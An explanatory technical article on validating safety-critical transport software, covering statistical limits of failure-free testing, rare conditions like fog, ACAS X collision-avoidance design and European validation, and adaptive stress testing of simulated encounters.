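# Adversarial and edge-case validation of safety-critical transport AI: collision avoidance, rail signalling and air traffic control support

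## What these systems do and why normal-condition testing is not enough

Much of the safety of modern transport depends on software that watches for danger and then warns a person, gives an instruction or applies the brakes itself. Validation shows that such a system is safe and fit for its real use, while verification shows only that it meets its written requirements. A system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous if the requirements overlook conditions such as fog or a computer restarting mid-shift. Adversarial and edge-case validation focuses on such conditions. An edge case is a rare or unusual situation, or a combination of ordinary ones, that the design or its tests may not have covered. An adversarial condition is one arranged to make the system fail, whether by an attacker or by a tester who uses a search algorithm to imitate one.

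### Avoiding, signalling, advising

Collision avoidance is the last safeguard against a crash. In aviation, airspace design and flight planning keep most aircraft apart (eastbound flights take odd altitudes, westbound flights even ones), and air traffic controllers separate most of the rest (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Onboard equipment matters mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, gives the pilots a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend, turn or hold a vertical rate. On the road, the nearest equivalent is automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras, radar or both to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and brakes if the driver does not. Obstacle detection on trains does a similar job for people, vehicles and debris on the track.

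A train usually cannot stop within the distance its driver can see, so rail signalling keeps trains apart by requiring each one to have permission to proceed. The interlocking, the core of the system, blocks any combination of routes, points and signals that could let trains collide. Automatic train protection enforces the speed limits that go with each permission.

Decision support for air traffic control leaves decisions to the controller. Computers on the ground process flight plans, display traffic and project where aircraft are going. Since the 1970s, when transponders began to report altitude, these computers have been able to warn controllers of conflicts before they happen. Newer tools also suggest how to resolve them. A bad suggestion does harm only if a controller acts on it, but a missing warning can also do harm because controllers come to rely on warnings.

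### Rules, tables and learned models

"Transport AI" covers several quite different kinds of software, and a test that suits one may be useless for another.

The collision avoidance system in most airliners today, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough vertical room. These rules are easy to read, but Katz and colleagues report that changing one of them can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that engineers struggle to foresee.

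Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the rules with a large table of numbers. Engineers specify how aircraft and pilots tend to behave, and how bad a collision is compared with a needless alert. An optimisation algorithm then calculates a penalty for each available advisory in every situation in the table, and in flight the system looks up the advisory with the lowest penalty. The table is not learned from examples and does not change during flight, although people often call the system AI.

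A learned model, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody specifies what it should do in cases between those examples. Researchers have trained networks to imitate the ACAS X table in less memory, so collision avoidance now exists as rules, tables and networks. Code coverage is a standard measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), of the train manufacturer Alstom, note in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that it does not carry over to learned models, because a single input can run every line of a network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will treat the next input. They also report that railways use AI only where safety does not depend on it, so rail signalling still uses conventional software. The probability calculations for rare failures, however, are the same for all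 three forms.

### How safe, and how anyone would know

A safety claim needs a stated operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as speed, weather, light and traffic, for which the makers designed the system. An ODD can be easy to write down. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a model that inspects photographs of welds, for which experts accepted images within a set range of brightness, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. It is harder outdoors. If the domain excludes dense fog, the system has to detect fog and respond safely. A car may be able to stop, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

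A safety claim also needs a number, the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures per hour that a safety function may have. Safety integrity levels (SILs) group these rates into four bands, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. On the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 functions, and control of the train doors is SIL 3. SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours, or about 11,400 years. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe it as one failure in 100,000 years, which fits the strict end of the band.

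How much testing would support such a claim? Suppose that a system goes through n independent trials and never fails. If its true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of so clean a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure probability would have less than a one in twenty chance of completing all n trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If each hour counts as a trial, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or roughly 34,000 years for one unit. Ladkin (2015) calculates the hours for each level in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical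 Software*, and the last column converts them to years.

| SIL | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Failure-free hours to support the upper limit of the band (95%) | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |

Ladkin points out, however, that IEC 61508, the general standard behind these levels, applies the numbers to whole safety functions, including hardware. It treats software faults as systematic and sets no failure rate for software alone.

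Testing many units in parallel shortens the time needed. Ten thousand units running day and night would accumulate the hours required for SIL 4 in under three and a half years. But a fleet that large is usually already carrying passengers, and the evidence is needed before the system enters service. Even the world's jet transports, which together fly a little over 75 million hours a year, would take about four years. If engineers correct a fault during that time, the corrected program is strictly a new one with no operating record.

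Butler and Finelli made the classic case that testing alone cannot show that life-critical software is reliable enough, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system met a target of one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights, ten thousand copies tested at once would take about 114 years to produce a single failure. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of data. The fitted curve implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target, and that finding the last one would take around 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

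The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, a death rate no worse than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles.

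Statistical testing is more practical for some systems. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) points out that 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence, and that many embedded programs are small enough to run millions of tests. Butler and Finelli also found that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. The statistics work best for functions that start, do one thing and reset, as some protection systems in nuclear power plants do. A collision avoidance system tracks moving traffic second by second, so it is much closer to the systems for which this testing is impractical.

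Learned models start far from these rates. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast them with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is measured per input and a hazard rate per hour. At ten inputs a second, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows one dangerous error in 3.6 trillion inputs, which makes the gap look larger. But most misread camera frames are harmless, and a system can combine many frames before it acts, so an accuracy score alone can't show whether a system meets a required hazard rate.

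### One foggy hour in a hundred

All of these calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in service. Ladkin requires the inputs in the test record to have the same distribution as the inputs in future use.

If a system fails once in 10,000 hours in clear weather and a hundred times as often in fog, and fog fills 1% of its working hours, about half of its failures will happen in fog. Over 100,000 hours of service, it will fail about ten times in 99,000 hours of clear weather and about ten times in 1,000 hours of fog. A real safety function would have to fail far less often than this, but the proportions would be the same.

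Suppose the developers also test for 100,000 hours, but their drivers mostly stay in when it is foggy, so fog makes up only 0.1% of the log. They should expect ten failures in clear weather and one in fog, with a 37% chance of seeing no fog failure at all. They would estimate the failure rate at a little over half its true value and would probably work on the clear-weather problems.

Even a test log with no failures can leave the failure rate in rare conditions poorly bounded. Suppose a system runs for 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, apparently enough for SIL 4, but only 0.1% of those hours are foggy. That is 300,000 hours of fog, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour in fog. If 1% of service hours are foggy, fog could contribute up to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour of service, ten times the 10⁻⁸ bound that the full log appears to support.

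Thick fog may make up far less than 1% of driving. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites a figure of 0.01% for typical driving in North America. At that frequency, a hundredfold increase in the failure rate would add only about 1% to total failures, and fog would have to make failure 10,000 times more likely to account for half of them. Fog can still matter, because the more reliable a system is in good conditions, the larger the share of its remaining risk that is likely to come from bad ones. For a system that fails once in 10⁸ clear hours, a 10,000-fold increase means one failure in 10,000 hours of thick fog, which would be impressive for a camera-based system.

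Running more tests in the same weather does not help much, and the tests may not count as independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses failure-free records in which the outcome of one run may depend on others. It concludes that assessors need additional evidence to rule out the pessimistic explanations for seeing no failures. One such explanation is that the tests never covered the conditions in which the system fails.

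### Where ordinary testing is thin

Five kinds of condition are badly sampled by ordinary running, for somewhat different reasons.

Low visibility is the condition developers can most easily picture, but data on it are still scarce. Foggy Driving, a collection of real foggy road scenes, has 101 images, according to *FogDrive* (2026), which describes how researchers have turned to synthetic fog. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, explains that fog does not last, so crews collecting data seldom encounter it, and most fog datasets come from test facilities or simulators. Bijelic and colleagues looked for bad weather in northern Europe. Over 10,000 km of driving, they labelled about 1,000 frames of dense fog and 5,500 of clear weather. They still judged the rare conditions too sparse to train on, so they trained on clear data and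 kept the bad weather for testing.

Sensor degradation is a partial loss of quality, for example from noise, bias, dirt, glare or dropouts. A degraded sensor is harder to detect than a dead one because it keeps sending plausible data. Carrying several kinds of sensor is only a partial remedy, because the same conditions affect each kind differently. In fog with visibility below 50 metres, Bijelic and colleagues found that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had a range of at most about 25 metres. Radar passed through the fog but gave only a coarse picture. Methods that processed each sensor separately and then merged the results could do worse than a single sensor, because their design relied on all the sensors agreeing. The 2021 survey found a serious lack of test material for strong light and dirty sensors, with even less in simulators and test facilities than in datasets.

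Traffic and behaviour can also depart from a design's assumptions. Engineers built TCAS for the airspace of the 1990s, and it began to give too many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew denser. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues say the system's fixed assumptions about how others would behave contributed to the accident. Recorded traffic is the natural source of test scenarios, but it contains few examples of anything new, such as a new type of aircraft, so designers have to rely on expert judgement for those cases.

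Backup modes run when something else has already gone wrong. A system may run on its main computer for years and then depend for a few minutes on failover, the switch from a failed computer or component to its backup. Maintenance functions can also go unused for long periods. Ladkin describes software with a debugging mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never occurred in the supplier's operating history, but a customer's application produces it occasionally, and the critical function fails each time. The software's long, excellent record does not predict these failures, even though the old and new inputs differ at only one point.

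Hostile interference covers jamming, false signals and doctored inputs. It can also expose weaknesses unrelated to an attack. In another of Ladkin's cases, developers told assessors that they had deliberately avoided making their software dependent on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Learned models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes, sometimes invisible to a person, that make the model give the wrong answer. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show one against a model that classifies signals.

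### Failures that somebody chooses

The fog calculation worked because fog has a frequency that does not depend on the system's weaknesses. An attacker may read the test report and wait until the system is at its weakest. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to an adversary, and show that the best way to spend a fixed defence budget differs between the two.

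Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, explain why a probability estimate can fail against an opponent even when the people making it are well calibrated. Suppose a defender's experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking picks the middle one, because the defender is probably ready for the top two and the bottom two probably will not work. The top two attacks now have a probability of zero because the experts ranked them as most likely.

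Secrecy does not remove the problem. In another example by the same pair, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each to 200,000. Under a conventional analysis, the defender expects B and protects only against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he attempts B with probability 0.6 and switches to A with probability 0.4. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The probability of attack A depends on what the attacker can learn, so the defender cannot treat it as a fixed quantity to estimate.

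For transport systems, this means that the 1% in the fog example has no counterpart for jamming or spoofing aimed at the system, and an attacker can also wait for fog before acting. Past frequencies are still useful for interference that nobody aims at the system, such as a jammer in a passing van whose driver wants to hide his own position, because it behaves roughly like weather.

Brown and Cox suggest choosing the option that does least badly across all the attack probabilities that remain possible. Testers can do something similar by asking how much effort it takes to cause a failure. For a learned model f and an input x, a robustness certificate is a number c such that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size less than c. This guarantee includes changes chosen by a clever attacker and doesn't depend on how probable they are. But it covers only that one input and the kinds of change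 that δ represents, so it probably doesn't cover a plastic bag over the camera.

### Five kinds of evidence

Since running a system and counting failures is not enough to show that it is safe, developers combine several kinds of evidence. Simulation covers far more situations than anyone could stage, and testers can oversample the dangerous ones and correct the statistics afterwards. Failure search, or falsification, looks for a scenario that makes the system fail, though finding none does not prove safety. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A small number of physical trials, using real equipment with real people and weather, check whether the simulations were right. In-service monitoring records what happens after deployment. For instance, TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report each time they issue a resolution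 advisory, and regulators and researchers collect these reports.

Developers usually assemble such material into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators are moving toward expecting similar evidence for learned systems. In 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told other aviation authorities that it wants evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It lists robustness testing and performance monitoring alongside ordinary verification and validation.

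## ACAS X: validating aircraft collision avoidance with simulated encounters and flight trials

Engineers have been collecting all these kinds of evidence on aircraft collision avoidance since the 1980s. ACAS X shares a problem with learned systems, although it is not one itself, because engineers tuned its table against a simulator.

### From rules to a table

TCAS uses its straight-line projections to calculate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. It alerts if the time and the distances fall below set limits. The time limit rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* (2025). TCAS then compares a standard climb with a standard descent, each starting after the assumed five-second delay, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical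 room. It chooses the strength of the manoeuvre after that. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the rules require 400 feet of vertical separation. Levelling off would leave too little and descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS selects 1,500 rather than 2,500. Further rules cover strengthening, weakening and reversing an advisory, and the specification of the logic is 744 pages long.

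All of this relies on a single predicted future. The designers of ACAS X replaced it with a range of futures and their probabilities. In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, five quantities describe a situation: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. A probability model gives the chance of each possible next situation, with the other aircraft accelerating up or down at random and the pilot taking a variable time to respond. The designers' penalties, or costs, are very large for a collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The cost of advisory a in situation s is then

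C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′),

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of each next situation s′, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory a′ available there. Dynamic programming solves this by starting at the moment of closest approach and working backwards. Suppose that a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1. If climbing one step before the end leaves a 10% chance of collision, it costs 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101. If staying silent leaves a 40% chance, it costs 400. The computer stores both numbers, takes the lower one as the value of that situation, and moves back a step.

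In flight, the system's measurements of height, range and bearing contain errors, so it assigns a probability to each possible situation and averages the costs in the table accordingly. Suppose the other aircraft is above with probability 0.6 and below with probability 0.4, and that moving towards it has a cost of 100 and moving away a cost of 10. Climbing then has an average cost of 64 and descending 46. If waiting has a cost of 40, because the system can still alert a second later, the best choice is to issue no advisory yet. Once the probability of "above" reaches 0.9, the average cost of descending falls to 19.

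When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". ACAS X adds a large penalty to any advisory that would conflict with the message.

### Making realistic encounters

Dangerous approaches between aircraft are too rare to record in sufficient numbers and too risky to stage in flight, so engineers generate them from an encounter model, a probability model fitted to recorded traffic. For ACAS X, they used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

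The model has to preserve correlations between flight characteristics. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce unrealistic combinations. A Bayesian network preserves these correlations by drawing each quantity from a distribution that depends on others already drawn, as in P(altitude, speed) = P(altitude) × P(speed | altitude). One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and another moves the encounter forward step by step. Where controllers are in contact with the aircraft, the model draws both flight paths together, because an instruction to one aircraft often affects the other. For aircraft flying visually without a controller's help, it draws the two paths independently.

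An encounter model describes a particular airspace. In a 2009 study of a TCAS upgrade, MIT Lincoln Laboratory counted one encounter every 61.3 flight hours in its American model, while European studies had found one every 431.5. TCAS scored better per encounter in the American model, but the estimated rate of near misses per flight hour was still higher because encounters were so much more frequent.

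### Near misses and risk ratios

Simulations usually count near mid-air collisions (NMACs) instead of collisions. An NMAC occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Counting NMACs lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs are actual collisions.

The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

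risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it.

Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots respond. The risk ratio, the share of NMACs that would remain, is therefore about 12.5% with one system and 1.6% with two. The Lincoln Laboratory study gives nearly the same figure for an unequipped intruder, 12.29%.

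The benefit in service is probably smaller. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, estimates in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every 3 years without TCAS and has one about every 10 years with it, a ratio of 0.3. The estimate is rough, but unequipped intruders alone would not explain the gap, since the simulated ratio against them is 0.125. Pilots who respond late, wrongly or not at all probably account for much of it. EUROCONTROL says that getting pilots to follow advisories would do more than improving the logic.

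A serious fault can also have little effect on the risk ratio. Investigators found after the Überlingen collision that TCAS version 7.0 performed very badly in "vertical chases", in which two aircraft at about the same height climb or descend together and one ignores its advisory or has no TCAS. Version 7.1 added a check on whether the manoeuvre was working and reversed it if necessary. Because vertical chases are so uncommon, this lowered the overall risk ratio against unequipped aircraft only from 12.45% to 12.29% in the Lincoln Laboratory study.

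EUROCONTROL separates unresolved near mid-air collisions (NMACs), which the system failed to prevent, from induced ones, which would not have happened without it. If 1,000 NMACs would occur without a system, a risk ratio of 0.125 could mean 125 unresolved NMACs, or 85 unresolved and 40 induced. A regulator is likely to object more strongly to a system that induces 40 NMACs than to one that induces none.

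Testers also count reversals, advisories that make aircraft cross each other's altitude, and advisories in encounters that were never dangerous. Pilots who receive too many needless alerts may start to ignore them, so these alerts can affect safety even though the simulated risk ratio does not include them.

### Simulating rare failures

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws encounters at random from the model, runs each with and without the system, and counts the NMACs. If the true probability of an NMAC is p, the relative error after n encounters is about 1/√(np). For p = 10⁻⁹, reducing the error to 10% would take a hundred billion encounters.

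Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated encounters needed by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving each a smaller weight. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves a late change of height. With the system switched on, 1% of these end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), compared with one in a million of the rest. The overall probability is 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so a plain run of 100,000 encounters would produce about one NMAC on average, with a one in three chance of none.

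If the tester now draws half of the 100,000 encounters from the late-change group, about 500 NMACs will appear there. These encounters are 500 times as common in the sample as they should be (0.5 instead of 0.001), so each NMAC counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted total is 500 × 0.002 = 1, and dividing by 100,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁵, which is close to the true value and based on hundreds of events.

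The remaining error comes from the ordinary encounters. Because the tester has halved their share, an NMAC among them counts as about two. Such an NMAC occurs in roughly one run in twenty and triples the estimate. The average is correct over many runs, but a tester who oversamples the wrong kind of encounter can get a falsely reassuring answer from most individual runs. One remedy is the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling over several rounds as failures turn up.

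Testers can also use simulators to look for failures without estimating how common those failures are. For instance, they can vary speeds and miss distances to create worst cases, or have a search algorithm choose the cases (adaptive stress testing).

### Flight trials, tuning and service

During the development of ACAS Xa, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. They used the tests to correct the simulator, collect pilots' opinions on the alerts and find performance problems. The flights could not measure the risk ratio. Even 279 random encounters without an NMAC would only show, by the rule of three, that the probability of an NMAC was below about 1.1% per encounter. The test encounters were also not random, because their scripts had to keep the aircraft safely apart throughout.

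In an operational evaluation, a kind of trial that uses airline pilots instead of test crews, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted traffic. The evaluation showed that the logic for traffic alerts (the warnings that come before an advisory) and the algorithms that track other aircraft needed changes. An earlier trial of TCAS had led its engineers to raise the altitude below which it stays silent. Such problems depend on real sensors and airspace, so a simulator may well miss them.

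Tuning the table took 15 months. Engineers simulated a version, compared its collision risk with its alert rates, changed the penalties or the logic by hand or with an optimisation algorithm, and simulated it again. They had to find a balance acceptable to regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Lowering the penalty for issuing an advisory, for instance, tends to prevent more collisions but also to produce more needless alerts.

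Collisions are too rare for analysts to judge from them whether a deployed system is working. Before the collision over Washington in January 2025, no jet airliner had been in a mid-air collision anywhere for nine years. Monitoring therefore concentrates on advisories. The TCAS Operational Performance Assessment programme in the United States matches each broadcast advisory with surveillance data on the aircraft nearby, so analysts can see what prompted it.

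One common cause of unwanted advisories is an aircraft that climbs or descends towards another and levels off 1,000 feet away, as planned. TCAS may warn of a conflict that was never going to happen, because a straight-line projection assumes the aircraft will continue to the other's altitude. EUROCONTROL calls these level-offs the main cause of unwanted advisories in Europe. Katz and colleagues say that monitoring such mismatches allowed the ACAS X developers to cut unwanted alerts dramatically.

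Monitoring also covers parts of the system that have had less testing. Engineers tested ACAS Xa's decision logic on simulated encounters equivalent to billions of flight hours, but its surveillance software on only tens of thousands of flight hours of data. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent surveillance bugs in TCAS equipment that had passed careful validation. Finding and correcting them took more than a year.

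### Europe's validation of ACAS Xa

Air traffic in Europe is different from that in the United States, so European regulators could not simply accept the American results. EUROCONTROL adapted Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model using more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. The data came from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018. The previous European model had used data from 2006 or earlier, and since then aircraft had begun to cruise higher and descend more slowly.

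EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1 and looked for measures on which the new system was worse. It narrowed the search for NMACs, much as importance sampling does, by limiting the safety set to encounters with a horizontal miss distance under 500 feet. It could do this because both systems give airliners only vertical advisories, which barely change how close the aircraft pass horizontally. Vertical separation alone then determined whether an encounter became an NMAC. The safety work took about 140 million simulations and three months of computing.

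Overall, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed their advisories and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also gave about 60% fewer advisories. TCAS did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, but the difference was much smaller than ACAS Xa's overall gain.

ACAS Xa also gave an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The European acceptability criteria, written during development, set a minimum of 95% and listed it among the requirements to be met without exception. EUROCONTROL treated the criteria as guidance. It found that all the missing advisories were in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and that their absence did not reduce safety in the simulations. It recommended accepting ACAS Xa, warning pilots in training that the system will give no advisory in some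 very close encounters, and monitoring it in service.

The simulated encounters represent about thirty billion flight hours, roughly 2,500 for every hour recorded. That makes the estimates precise but adds no kinds of encounter beyond those the model can build from its data, and only 22,876 recorded encounters contributed to the safety model. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that a single unforeseen type could dominate the risk when the ratio is this low. It included no future changes in traffic and ran no European simulations with three or more aircraft, for which it had too few recordings. (Simultaneous advisories against two intruders make up less than 1% of the total.)

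European Union law now allows airliners with more than 19 passenger seats to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1, FlightGlobal reports. According to EASA, ACAS Xa is the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace.

### Errors during the encounter

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, objects to how these validations handle uncertainty. His centre helped develop the simulator that EUROCONTROL used, and he runs it differently.

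Altimeters have small errors, so two aircraft may be closer than their instruments indicate. The usual method simulates an encounter with perfect altimeters, then adds a random error to the final vertical distance. EUROCONTROL used this method but also ran simulations with other kinds of surveillance noise. Stroeve includes the altimeter error from the start of the simulation, so it can change which advisory the pilots receive.

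In one of Stroeve's examples, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and only one pilot responds. Without sensor errors, that pilot gets an instruction to keep descending and, five seconds later, one to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, the pilot can instead get an instruction to descend faster, causing an NMAC. The combined altimeter error in his examples has a standard deviation of 76 feet. The usual method, which adds this error afterwards, would need an error of nearly 17 standard deviations to reduce 1,376 feet to less than 100, so it would in effect rule this NMAC out. Across the critical encounters he studied, the vertical distances formed two clusters, one below 200 feet and one at 1,000 feet or more, which a bell curve around a single predicted distance cannot reproduce.

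He then compared the methods on four sets of 50,000 encounters, all between aircraft on course for an NMAC. The table shows how much the estimated NMAC probability increased when he added altimeter errors during the simulation instead of afterwards.

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
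| Turns and changes in vertical speed | 5.8% | 10% |

These increases are relative, and the 63% increase starts from a small number because sensor errors add very little risk in encounters with only horizontal turns. Stroeve did not weight the encounters by how often they occur, so the figures cannot be used to correct a published risk ratio. They do cast doubt on small differences between systems, because the usual method overstates the performance of ACAS Xa more than that of TCAS.

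In most of Stroeve's simulations, pilots' responses made more difference than sensor errors or the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. A late response can be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one did nothing. When that pilot responded slowly, he began to level off just as the system reversed its advice, and the encounter ended in an NMAC. Van Beek (2021), in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, a master's thesis that Stroeve co-supervised, also found both systems most sensitive to altimeter bias and to whether and how quickly pilots respond. ACAS Xa generally had fewer NMACs, but more pessimistic assumptions about pilots and altimeters usually affected it more.

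European testers had more realistic pilot models available. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), from the European air traffic research programme, describes one based on the range of responses seen in practice. EUROCONTROL's 2022 validation used only a standard pilot, who always responds to a first advisory after five seconds, and a pilot who never responds, so it could not have revealed the slow-pilot case in Stroeve's example.

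ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, adds guidance on staying well clear of other traffic before an advisory becomes necessary. Stroeve simulated two drones converging at 45 degrees and the same speed, with one remote pilot following this guidance after a 12-second delay. That pilot's drone turned away, turned back towards its route when the guidance allowed, then had to turn away again, and never got past the other. Programmers call this livelock, where two processes keep acting but neither finishes. When both pilots followed the guidance, the drones could keep pushing each other off course. At a higher speed, one drone did get past, after flying an extra 10.6 km. A test that counts only NMACs would count livelock as a success. However, Stroeve's examples don't show how often livelock would occur, and a real pilot might abandon the guidance sooner.

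### A separate simulator for approval

Stroeve suggests that excessive tuning may explain why ACAS Xa's performance worsened more than TCAS's when he changed the altimeter errors. He has not demonstrated this, but the mechanism is plausible. If engineers compare ten versions of a table, all with a true risk ratio of 0.10, and the simulator's simplifications make each look up to 0.01 better or worse, they will choose the one that scores 0.09. Simulating another billion encounters will still give 0.09, only more precisely, because the simulator has the same simplifications. A simulator with different simplifications would probably score that table near 0.10.

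Hand-written rules can also be tuned too closely, but an expert can read a rule and judge whether it makes sense. That is harder with an 80-megabyte table of numbers, especially as the published standard for ACAS Xa omits the probability model and costs used to produce it. Developers of learned models keep their test data separate from their training data for the same reason. ACAS Xa needs separate test models of pilots, sensors and aircraft as well as separate test encounters, because the models used in development also shaped the table during those 15 months.

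By that standard, the European validation was only partly independent. It used different traffic, and outside organisations checked samples of its encounters on their own simulators. But it added altimeter errors after the simulation, as the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had done when it validated ACAS Xa in 2018. That method goes back to a 1992 study of TCAS. Stroeve wants approval tests to vary pilot behaviour and sensor errors independently of the designers' models. If engineers began tuning ACAS X on his simulator, regulators would need a different one for approval.

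## Searching for failures and proving their absence in ACAS X

Random simulation is inefficient for studying failures in a system that rarely fails. While ACAS X was in development, researchers working with its designers tried two alternatives: using a learning algorithm to steer simulated encounters towards a collision, and proving mathematically which advisories are safe. A search can run the real software in a detailed simulator, but it cannot rule out failures it has not found. A proof can rule out failures, but only in a model simple enough to reason about.

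### Steering towards a collision

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). An algorithm controls the simulator's disturbances, which are events normally left to chance, such as pilots' turns and climbs. It searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

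The probability matters because testers can make almost any system fail if they allow events that are unlikely enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so it reveals little about the quality of a self-driving car.

The algorithm learns from a reward, which it receives at each step of the simulation:

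- R, a fixed bonus, if the encounter ends in an NMAC
- −d, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft, if the encounter ends without one
- log p(x | s), where p is the probability of disturbance x in situation s, at every step before the end.

The distance penalty lets the algorithm rank failed attempts by how close the aircraft came. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so likelier sequences of events score higher. Suppose one route to an NMAC needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another needs three with a probability of 0.1 each. Their logarithms add up to −6.0 and −6.9, so the first route scores higher despite its one very unusual event. A third route needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each, but the aircraft miss by 300 feet. It scores about −302, so both NMACs would score higher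 even if the bonus for reaching one were zero.

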